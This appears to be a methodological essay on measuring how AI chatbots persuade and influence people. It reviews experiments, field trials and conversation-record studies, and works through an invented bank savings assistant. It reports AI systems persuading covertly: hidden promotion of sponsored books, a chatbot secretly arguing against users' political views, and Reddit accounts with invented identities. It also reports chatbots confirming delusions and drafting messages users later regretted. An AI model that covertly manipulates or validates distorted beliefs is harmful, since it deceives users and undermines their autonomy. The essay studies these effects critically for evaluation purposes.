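In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) varied how much and how fast the AI wrote while using the same kind of model. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions.

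The AI changed attitudes to UK policies more than any human group did. Ordinary participants moved people by 4.7 points relative to an unrelated chat, and elite debaters moved them by 8.3. The AI's effect was 4.6 points larger than the debaters'. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

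The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers restricted it to the debaters' pace. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second. When it was limited to about 55 words per message and delayed by about 92 seconds, the difference was 0.0 points, with an interval of −1.7 to 1.6. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. A company could make the same change to its product without retraining the model, and an evaluator who recorded only the model's name could not explain the drop.

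Because the restriction made messages both shorter and slower, the experiment can't show which change mattered. A factorial design that varied message length and reply speed independently would separate their effects. The number of claims is a plausible explanation, since it closely tracked persuasiveness across 13 conditions, but the researchers didn't assign claim counts at random.

### How long the change lasts

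In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a US, Canadian or Polish election. The conversations changed candidate preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to published reading notes on the paper. In their 2025 experiments on issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

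Less of the effect remains after several months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in their comparison with experts about the same policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, and people who return to a survey may differ from those who don't, though return rates were similar for the AI and human groups.

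The effect on actions was large at first but did not last as long. The researchers gave people a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21p relative to an unrelated chat, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by 7p. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either. A claim that an AI changes behaviour should therefore state how long after the conversation the behaviour was measured.

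### Who is easier to persuade

Most of these experiments were large enough to look for differences between users. Hackenburg and colleagues examined 14 characteristics and, after correcting for the number of tests, found that only two significantly affected the AI's advantage over human persuaders. The advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. It was also larger among people who began less favourable to the position (8.7 points compared with 3.7), perhaps partly because they had further to move.

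These figures measure the gap between AI and human persuaders, not how much the AI's own effect varies across groups. A group that is easy for everyone to persuade could show an ordinary gap. Still, the figures suggest that familiar categories such as age and party are poor predictors of who needs protection, and that it makes sense to start the bank with knowledge.

#### Do warnings protect people?

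An evaluator can randomise what a user learns about the system beforehand, though not the user's age. Two studies from 2026 randomised this information and reached opposite conclusions.

In a *Science Advances* study, people wrote about social issues with an AI writing assistant that suggested slanted text. Their attitudes shifted towards the assistant's position, and warning them about the bias didn't reduce the shift.

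By contrast, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a short warning cut the change in people's views by about half. Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed either housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. In the second experiment, another group also learned which side the AI would take, but this extra detail made no detectable difference.

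The warning's effect is credible because the researchers assigned it at random, but its size is less certain. Pooling the percentage reductions for each topic gives 48%, or "about half". Pooling the reductions in points gives 2.1, which is about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change without a warning. The results presumably differ because the two calculations weight the topics differently. The 8.4 is also very imprecise, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. Because the AI argued against everyone who held a clear opinion, part of that change may be extreme first answers becoming milder by chance, as may have happened in the study by Eder and colleagues. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

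Several differences could explain the conflict between the two studies, but the most important is probably how the influence worked. A chatbot's argument comes from outside the user, so a user who has been warned can treat it with suspicion and look for counterarguments. A writing assistant suggests words that the user may adopt as her own. After writing a paragraph in favour of a policy, she may come to agree with it even if she knows that the assistant suggested some of the phrases. If this is right, warnings help people resist a chatbot's argument but do little when people have helped to write the argument themselves.

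The content of a warning may matter too. Telling people that someone may have instructed a system to persuade them alerts them to a possible motive, whereas telling them that the system is biased only describes its output. Orchinik and Rand based their warning on the theory that people resist when they recognise an attempt to persuade them. This might also explain why their warning worked, whereas merely learning that a partner was an AI made people argue less in Tomaino's studies. But recognition does not fully protect people. Nature Asia (2025) reports that many participants in the election experiments shifted their views despite knowing that the AI would try to persuade them.

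Chance is another possible explanation. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, with 1,216 participants, the effect of the general warning just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). A study of similar size could fail to detect the effect of a warning that worked.

A factorial experiment could resolve much of the conflict between the existing studies. Researchers would assign people to use either a chatbot or a writing assistant, with or without a warning, and keep the topics, wording and kind of participants the same. If the type of system explains the conflict, the warning will reduce the chatbot's effect more than the writing assistant's. Detecting that interaction effect would require a considerably larger experiment than either existing study.

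A warning that weakens an AI's influence can also stop people from believing accurate information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the view most academic economists hold, to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Orchinik and Rand's warning didn't significantly lower trust in AI in general, but they tested it only on contested political questions. The bank should check that a warning weakens the savings assistant's push towards the high-risk fund without also stopping novices from believing accurate information about fees.

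### When the chatbot changes its position

All these designs treat the system as an input that researchers set and the user receives. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured changes in both the user and the system. They recruited 266 US adults and gave each a topic, such as whether parents should use GPS trackers for their children. Some read a statement against their own view and could search the web. Others debated the topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which began on the opposite side. For half of the debaters, the model also had personal details such as their occupation, attitudes and written opinion on the topic.

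Participants rated their agreement before and after the conversation on a nine-point scale, which the researchers reduced to five points. To measure the model's final position, the researchers gave it the conversation and asked it to rate its own agreement in the same way.

| Condition | Average movement by participants | Average movement by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing statement | 0.75 | none |
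| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Chatbot with personal details | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The chatbots mostly moved towards the participants, and moved further than the participants did. The average distance between a participant and the standard chatbot fell from 3.5 points to 1.7.

People who read the statement moved too, so the comparison shows only that debating added little to reading, not that the chatbots had no influence. With about 80 people in each group, the study could reliably detect an added effect of roughly half a point on the five-point scale but would often miss smaller ones. The measure also counts movement in either direction, so it treats people who became more opposed to the chatbot's view the same as people who moved toward it. Jiang and colleagues conclude that personal details amplified the movement on both sides, but the differences between the two chatbots, 0.29 for the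 model and 0.06 for participants, are small enough to be due to chance.

The result still exposes a problem for experiments. A chatbot assigned to oppose a participant may half agree with her by the tenth minute. Suppose the invented assistant has instructions to treat both funds evenly. A customer who arrives excited about the high-risk fund may lead it to describe that fund more enthusiastically, while a cautious customer may lead it to describe the same fund more cautiously. The two customers would then receive different advice even though the bank had assigned them the same system.

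The bank should therefore score the assistant's position at every turn. To measure how giving way affects customers, it would have to build one version of the assistant that holds its position and one that adapts, then assign customers to them at random. Comparing customers whose assistant stayed neutral with those whose assistant gave way isn't enough, because the customers helped cause the difference. Those who argue hardest may sway the assistant and also be the least likely to change their own minds.

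### What assignment leaves out

Random assignment makes these comparisons fair by removing the user's choice, but in ordinary use that choice partly determines the effect. The people being persuaded in the expert study were paid and spent a median of 14 minutes on a policy they hadn't chosen. Few people would do that unprompted, and those who would may not respond like the rest. The researchers also told the models to persuade, and most researchers had no reason to test how the same models behave when users bring their own topics.

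Assignment also fixes exposure, because everyone in a treatment group has the conversation. Outside the experiment, the number of people who see a message tends to vary far more than its persuasiveness, as Hackenburg and colleagues note. In the invented trial, the assistant with memory raised novices' high-risk share by 15 points. If only 5% of the bank's novices chose to open it, and they responded like the participants, the average rise across all novices would be 0.75 points.

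Novices who choose to use the assistant may not respond like the participants. They may already be tempted by risk, or be the most anxious to avoid it. The bank can learn something about this by asking all participants, before assignment, whether they would use the assistant if it were optional, and treating the answer as another feature of the user. But these answers are only predictions, and some people who say no will use the assistant when the market falls.

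## Measuring influence in ordinary use

In a field experiment, researchers still randomly assign each person a version of the system, but people then use it over weeks for whatever they like. Many never raise the subject on which the versions differ. The result therefore depends both on how strongly the system influences people who discuss that subject with it and on how many people do.

### Randomising a system that people already use

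Suppose the invented bank moves its savings assistant into the general help chatbot in its app, where most customers ask about lost cards and late payments. One version dwells on the high-risk fund's gains, and the other gives gains and losses equal space. To find out whether the slanted version changes what customers do with their savings, the bank could run an eight-week trial:

1. Assign customers to versions, not conversations. A customer who met both versions in one week would carry the influence of one into the other. Couples with joint savings should get the same version.
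2. Freeze both versions for the whole trial. If the provider replaces the model in week five, switch both groups on the same day.
3. Record when each customer first raises the subject of savings, in both groups.
4. Survey both groups on fixed dates, outside the chatbot, and mix the questions about savings with questions about other things. A survey entirely about risk would send people to the chatbot to ask about risk.
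5. Analyse everyone assigned, including customers who stopped using the chatbot in the first week.

The last step gives the effect on everyone assigned to the slanted version, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. The effect on customers who actually met the slant is a different number. A rule of thumb connects the two:

*average effect on everyone assigned = share exposed × average effect on those exposed*

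If 10% of customers ask about savings and the slanted version moves them by 7 points, the average over all customers moves by 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 points. A bank worried about the total risk its customers carry needs the 0.7-point average, while the 7-point effect is more relevant to a customer who is about to ask where to put her savings.

The rule works only if the slanted version has no effect on customers who never meet the slant. But the instructions that produce the slant might also make the chatbot more cheerful about everything, leaving people who only asked about a lost card more willing to take risks. If the other 90% moved by 0.2 points, the average shift across all customers would be 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.88 points. A bank that divided this by the 10% exposed would estimate the effect on them as 8.8 points instead of 7.

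The bank can avoid the division by comparing only the customers in each group who raised savings, from the moment they did so. This is fair as long as the chatbot version doesn't affect who raises the subject. If the slanted chatbot brought up the fund unprompted, its group would include people with only a passing interest, and the comparison would no longer be fair. This method needs far fewer people. With a standard deviation of 20, an 80% chance of detecting the 0.7-point difference takes about 26,000 customers. The same chance of detecting the 7-point difference takes about 260 customers who ask about savings, or about 2,600 customers in all.

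In political science, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates a "receive" step from an "accept" step, since a message has to reach people before they can agree with it. Most laboratory studies measure only the "accept" step.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports a preregistered field experiment that measured the two steps together. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation with an AI that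 openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a two-answer question about the policy, the effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Kalla also worked on the survey experiments in which Chen and colleagues found chatbots more persuasive than campaign advertising, which gives the conclusion some weight.

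The estimated effect of 0.034 is small, and the true effect may be zero. If the three arms were of equal size, chance alone could move the estimate by about 0.085 in either direction. Adjusting for people's initial opinions would narrow that range, but it would rule out zero only if initial opinions predicted final ones extremely well. Effects much above 0.12 look unlikely with or without the adjustment.

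What the covert arguments did to the people who met them is harder to say, because it depends on how many participants brought the policy up. The rule of thumb gives these possibilities:

| Share of participants who met the covert arguments | Implied effect on those who did (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 9.4% | 0.36 |

In the top row, almost everyone heard the arguments and hardly anyone changed their mind. In the bottom row, few people heard them, but the covert arguments worked as well as an open conversation. The headline figures are consistent with both rows. The difference matters little for public opinion as a whole, since the average effect is small either way, but it matters a great deal to anyone applying the result to a subject that users raise every day.

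The comparison between the two persuasive arms also favours the open conversation if participants answered straight after it, as they do in most such studies, because some of the covert influence had weeks to fade. If the open conversation's effect faded over a month as much as GPT-4o's did in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would fall to between 0.13 and 0.15, still about four times the covert effect.

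The experiment is good evidence that covert argument on one economic policy, by one chatbot, changed few minds in eight weeks. Survey experiments estimate the effect of a conversation that takes place, and the field result doesn't show that these estimates are wrong. The third arm also found a large effect of this sort. Survey experiments "overstate the risk" if their figures are read as the effect on a whole population, because most people never have the conversation.

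The chatbot also argued only against what people already thought. An operator with a political aim would push everyone in the same direction, so it would encourage many users in their existing views. Covert encouragement might have a larger effect than covert opposition, as open support did in the University of Michigan study of personal dilemmas.

### People who come for advice

People who ask a chatbot to help them choose have raised the subject themselves and often have no firm view to defend. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied such people in two experiments with 2,012 participants, who each picked an e-book to receive from a large catalogue. Participants didn't know that a fifth of the books were sponsored. Those who used a traditional search engine chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, barely more often than if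 they had picked at random. The figure was 40.7% with a chatbot that promoted the sponsored books while hiding its aim, and about 61% when the chatbot didn't have to hide it.

Concealment therefore removed roughly half of the chatbot's advantage over search. This supports one explanation of the field result, that covert persuasion is weaker because the system can't argue openly. But the covert chatbot still nearly doubled how often people chose sponsored books in a single session. Few people care much which free book they get, though, and opinions on economic policy are presumably firmer.

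Financial choices are a better test, and one experiment comes close to the invented savings assistant. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people who chose that fund by over 20 percentage points, and a chatbot promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was no weaker when the researchers presented it as a bank's own and disclosed the bank's interest. Paid human advisers also influenced people's choices, but significantly less.

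Even an AI assistant with no covert agenda can influence people who ask it for advice. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly gave some of them up to five minutes with an AI assistant to discuss inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. These participants mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally told them to cut back. The advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. It left their uncertainty and their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged, so a trial that measured only beliefs would have found very little effect.

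Everyone in the book and fund experiments had to make the choice that the chatbot was trying to influence, so exposure was close to 100%. Exposure would be lower in ordinary use, though surely higher for shopping and budgeting than for any single economic policy. An eight-week trial like Kalla's, but with product recommendations instead of politics, would measure how much lower it is.

### Taking the chatbot away

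A trial that compares two versions of a chatbot can't show how using a chatbot affects people compared with not using one. iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad* describes a trial in which researchers from Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, one group for 14 days and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and logged any violations.

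After two weeks, the people in the 14-day group were slightly less lonely than the others (a difference of 0.10, p = 0.03). Two weeks after they resumed using AI, the difference was 0.16. They also reported seeing more people in person, and some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they used to give to the AI. The researchers detected no change in participants' emotional state or general psychological wellbeing.

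This result is interesting but shaky. The researchers had planned the sample to detect differences of 0.3 or more, and a smaller difference that reaches significance in a trial of that size is often an overestimate. Dropout is the bigger worry. In the 14-day group, 85.9% of participants completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group had busy social lives, those who remained would look lonelier for that reason alone. A long trial should therefore plan to follow up with people who stop answering.

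The trial also provides little evidence about companionship, since more than 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night because she has nobody else could become lonelier if researchers took it away.

### How many voters reply to a chatbot

During the 2026 US midterm campaign, some candidates used chatbots to hold text conversations with voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the Democratic firm Vector Political sent over 3 million messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 for every 100 messages. The share of voters who replied may be higher, because one voter can receive several messages. Ace Parsi's campaign for Congress in West Virginia sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 recipients, or 1.7%, had a conversation with the chatbot.

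A partner at Vector says that 10% to 20% of the few people who reply stay for at least an hour, whereas the median conversation in the US election experiment lasted about six minutes. An hour of texting may include long silences, and the figure is the firm's own, but it suggests that exposure is very unequal.

How often a campaign contacts a voter depends partly on what the voter has said. The vendor Convos.ai scores each voter's support for the candidate from 0 to 100, and campaigns use the scores to decide whom to contact again. If a campaign later found that the voters it contacted most were its strongest supporters, this would not show that the contact had persuaded them, because the campaign had chosen them for their support.

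Exposure this low makes a real effect almost impossible to detect. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot shifted Trump supporters by almost 4 points on a 100-point scale. If Parsi's chatbot shifted the 1.7% exposed to it by that much, the average over everyone texted would rise by about 0.07 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, a trial that randomly withheld texts from half the voters would need about 6 million voters in total to detect that difference.

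The campaign could run a cheaper experiment by texting everyone, waiting for replies, and then randomly giving each person who replies either the persuasive conversation or a neutral one about where and how to vote. It would need about 1,800 people to reply, which would take roughly 100,000 texts. Multiplying the average effect on those people by the reply rate would estimate the average effect on everyone texted, provided that an unanswered text has no effect.

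### Why laboratory persuasion is hard to find in the world

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's persuasiveness in studies does not carry over outside them. AI beats expert human persuaders in experiments, and every campaign and intelligence agency can use it, so its influence should be visible somewhere, but he sees no evidence of it.

In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that the gap exists because political views are hard to change, people are sceptical of political messages, and those messages compete for attention with everything else. Participants in the big experiments, by contrast, took part because researchers paid them. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper by political scientists, makes the related prediction that most people will go on consuming little political news however widely they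 use AI.

The midterms seem to support the sceptics. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that advertisers spent at least $187 million on AI-generated political ads, and that more than 90% of that money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* adds that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew attention mostly from within their own circles.

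The accounts illustrate low exposure well. The ads are much weaker evidence, because the Democrats won by a landslide that year and nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the ads. Ads also differ from conversations, and many of these were deliberately absurd (one put the Democratic candidate and his allies inside a Trojan horse), so their failure is little evidence about whether a chatbot that patiently answers objections could persuade people.

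Evidence would also be missing if nobody had looked in a way that could find it. As the texting example shows, a chatbot could be as persuasive in the field as in the laboratory and still have no detectable effect on an election result. Experts quoted by CNA caution that some interference may not have been discovered yet.

Some evidence of persuasion in ordinary use comes from a covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts there for about four months. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. The reported success rates were 17% to 18% for the two best versions, against about 3% for human users. Since 137 deltas from 1,783 comments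 is only about 8%, those rates must count something other than comments, and a fair comparison would have to count human successes in the same way. The human commenters also chose their own threads. Still, users who hadn't signed up for a study credited AI comments with changing their minds. They had, however, come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, so the AI didn't have to get their attention first.

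The sceptics' best evidence concerns the share of people exposed, and the laboratory studies measure the effect on those exposed, so much of the dispute disappears when the two are considered separately. Both can be right, and for political persuasion in 2026 they probably are. The remaining disagreement is about whether exposure will stay low. It could rise quickly if people start asking chatbots whom to vote for, and campaigns may tolerate low reply rates because chatbot conversations are cheap. Simon cites a 2025 estimate by Chen and colleagues that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. If that is right, campaigns have a reason to keep texting even though nearly everyone ignores the messages.

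### Consent, debriefing and stopping rules

The Zurich team didn't ask the forum's users for consent and contacted its moderators only after collecting the data. The forum's rules banned undisclosed bots. Some of the accounts used invented identities, including that of a male survivor of sexual assault, to make their arguments more convincing. The moderators called this psychological manipulation, and the researchers abandoned the study after the backlash. An apology to every user who replied would still not have reached the people who only read the threads.

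The usual defence of secrecy is that people who know about an influence attempt will resist it, which would spoil the measurement. The evidence is mixed. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, and telling participants that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. The estimated loss was 1.8 points, with an interval from a loss of 6.1 to a gain of 2.5. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion on UK policy issues, but one of its disclosure cards showed participants the chatbot's instructions word for word, far more than a consent form needs to reveal.

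A general form of consent is a reasonable compromise. The hypothetical bank could tell everyone who joins the trial that some versions of the chatbot may favour certain products, that it won't say which until the end, and that they can leave at any time. A mention of "research" deep in the terms of service would not be enough. Both groups would read the same text, so the comparison would remain fair. The measured effect might be somewhat smaller than among customers who had not read it, and the bank should say so when it reports the result.

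Debriefing has to do more than reveal the deception. Inside Retail's *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response* describes a study in which 179 people did everyday tasks with a chatbot without knowing that the study was about advertising. Half of those who received disclosed ads said they hadn't noticed any advertising language. People who didn't notice an influence can't correct for it, and a paragraph of explanation may not help them much. The bank should tell customers in the slanted group what their version left out, give them the missing facts about losses, and then ask again how they would divide their savings. If their answers stay above those of the other group, the debriefing has not fully reversed the trial's effect. Customers who dropped out need the same information.

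Debriefing can't return money that someone lost in a falling market, so the bank also needs to write a stopping rule before the trial starts. Under this rule, the bank might end the trial if the slanted group's actual savings in the high-risk fund rise more than 3 points above the other group's, and contact any customer who moves more than half of her savings in a week. Someone outside the product team should check the figures. A team that tests for a significant difference every week for eight weeks has nearly a one-in-five chance of finding one by luck. That may be acceptable for a safety check, but a trial that stops at a high point will tend to exaggerate the effect, and the published estimate should correct for this.

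Better still, the bank can often learn the same thing without adding influence. If its current chatbot already dwells on the fund's gains, the bank can leave some customers with that version and give others a more balanced one. The difference between the groups measures the slant's effect, and no customer sees more slant than she would have without the trial. The bank would still owe an explanation to the customers it left with the slanted version, especially if it suspected the slant before the trial.

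## Using conversation records and simulated users

Some questions can't be answered with a randomised trial. Nobody could ethically assign people in a mental health crisis to a chatbot that confirms their delusions, and a company that discovers a problem in last year's product can't go back and randomise who used it. An evaluator can still study records of past conversations or use simulated users, which are language models playing the part of a person. Records come from real people, but it is hard to tell from them what caused a change. Simulated users let the evaluator control the whole experiment, but they may not respond as people would.

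### Steps for studying records

Suppose the invented bank has given its savings assistant to every customer who wants it, so it has no comparison group. With its customers' permission, it could study their conversations as follows:

1. Sample from all the conversations in a fixed period. Complaints are easier to collect, but they come from customers with strong feelings. Heavy users also produce far more conversations than others, so a bank that wants to describe its customers should sample customers first and then conversations.
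2. Classify the sample. People label some conversations by hand, for instance as slanted or balanced, and the bank checks a language model's labels against theirs. If the model does well enough, it can act as an automated judge for the rest.
3. Link the labels to survey answers or account records. A transcript contains what the assistant wrote, but seldom whether the customer later moved her money.
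4. Follow the same customers over time, if possible from before their first conversation.

### When most of the flags are wrong

Small error rates cause large problems when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 conversations are manipulative, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would then flag 900 manipulative conversations and 1,980 that are not manipulative.

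| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not manipulative | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

Only 31% of the flagged conversations are manipulative, so a team that reported the flagged share as the rate of manipulation would get 2.88%, nearly three times the true rate. The judge's overall accuracy of 97.9% does not reveal this error, since a judge that never flagged anything would be correct on 99% of conversations.

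A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct the total:

*true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)*

Here that gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 0.01, or 1%. But the result is sensitive to small errors in the estimated false alarm rate. If the team had estimated that rate as 2.5% instead of 2%, it would have calculated a true share of 0.43%. The team therefore needs people to check a large random sample of the conversations that the judge passed, as well as those it flagged.

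Long conversations are also more likely to be flagged by mistake if one flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation. If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it would wrongly flag about 5% of harmless 10-message conversations and 39% of harmless 100-message ones. Heavy users would then look more troubled simply because they write more.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

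Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They measured potential rather than actual disempowerment because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next.

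A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of potential. For example, an assistant that confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot would be rated severe for false beliefs. The model also wrote summaries, which the team grouped by similarity to study patterns without reading private chats.

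Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two kinds were rarer. In about one in 300 conversations, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

The team also found signs that the harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. But false alarms would push the figures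 up, and a user who tells Claude that it has opened her eyes may have been almost convinced before the conversation began. In the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, users most often sought validation and built on it when they got it.

Over 95% of the judge's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a weak check because the scale has only four levels. A judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". False alarms can also greatly inflate such low rates. The 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations, and a judge that wrongly rated 0.05% of harmless conversations as severe would produce about 750 false alarms. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

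To look for a trend, the researchers classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. This was partly because people discussed high-risk topics more often, but the rates also rose within those topics. The new models may have contributed, and users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. It may also be that models made fewer ordinary mistakes and so drew fewer ratings from people complaining about them, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of the total. The study can't separate these explanations. It also analyzed each conversation on its own, so it couldn't follow users over time.

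### Emotional use of ChatGPT

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) did follow individuals. The team, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used 25 automated classifiers to search over 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user expressing affection or the chatbot using a pet name. They compared "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on at least one day, with a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode.

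The researchers also received 4,076 responses to a short survey and linked them to users' accounts. Among the roughly 400 people with both survey answers and mostly English conversations, those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with emotional cues. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect something users would recognise, but it comes only from people who chose to answer the survey.

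Emotional use was very uneven. Among about 6,000 English-speaking power users, most set off any given classifier in under 1% of their conversations or not at all, while a few set it off in more than half. When the team fitted a line to each user's daily rate, most lines were flat or falling, but a minority rose. The team couldn't tell from the records whether ChatGPT had encouraged those users or something had happened in their lives, such as a divorce.

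To learn more about causes, the team also ran a 28-day trial. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen conversations. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. On average, they were less lonely at the end but socialised less. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

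People who used ChatGPT longer finished lonelier, but they chose how long to use it, so this result is only a correlation even though the trial was randomised. The same problem affects a more encouraging result, that both voice versions were associated with less loneliness than text after the researchers adjusted for time spent. The assigned version may have influenced how long people used ChatGPT, since the engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users. People who spent ten hours talking may therefore differ from people who spent ten hours typing in ways that random assignment was meant to rule out.

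### People who were already changing

Self-selection occurs when the people who choose a system differ from those who don't. In the ChatGPT study's initial set of 398,707 ordinary conversations, for example, most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. When the trial assigned people to voice or text, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice produced more emotional cues. They concluded that people who want emotional engagement choose voice. The trial may also have reduced emotional conversation, since most of it is voluntary and many participants had set topics.

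The choice to use the assistant can depend on a change already under way. For example, customers who start using the invented assistant might have held 30%, 34% and 38% of their savings in the high-risk fund over the previous three quarters, and 42% after a quarter of use, while customers who never use it stay at 30%. Comparing the two groups suggests an effect of 12 percentage points, and comparing users before and after suggests 4. But the users' share was already rising by 4 points a quarter, so the assistant may have had no effect.

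Older records help the bank spot this, but they can't establish whether the assistant affected customers' risk-taking. The rise in risk-taking might have stopped without the assistant, or an inheritance might have led customers both to open the assistant and to take more risk. Adjusting for age and wealth removes only differences that the bank has recorded.

Combining several correlations can also lead to a false conclusion. In the ChatGPT trial, the people who socialised least at the start tended to socialise more by the end than they had at the start. Phang and colleagues suggest that this may partly be extreme first answers becoming milder by chance. But people who socialised less at the start also used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and people who used it more tended to socialise less by the end (−0.22). From these two correlations alone, one might wrongly infer that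 ChatGPT made the least sociable people withdraw further.

### Predictions that help to make themselves true

Records become harder to interpret when a system acts on its own guesses about users. In an opinion piece, *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* (2026), Kim describes a system that predicts that someone will become socially withdrawn. It then recommends fewer unfamiliar activities, and she withdraws. The prediction looks accurate partly because the system helped bring about the result. A system that responded by successfully encouraging her to see friends would look wrong, even if its prediction had been right. (Researchers call predictions that influence their own outcomes "performative".)

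Suppose the invented assistant tags 1,000 customers as open to risk and mentions the high-risk fund to them more often. Of these customers, 420 buy more of the fund, compared with 300 who would have done so without the extra mentions. The bank sees that 42% of tagged customers bought more and attributes all of it to the tag's accuracy, although the assistant caused 12 of those percentage points.

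The bank could separate the two by recording the tag for everyone but letting the assistant use it for only a random half of them. If the bank can't randomise this, it can check the tag against purchases made before the assistant started using it, although the market may have changed since then.

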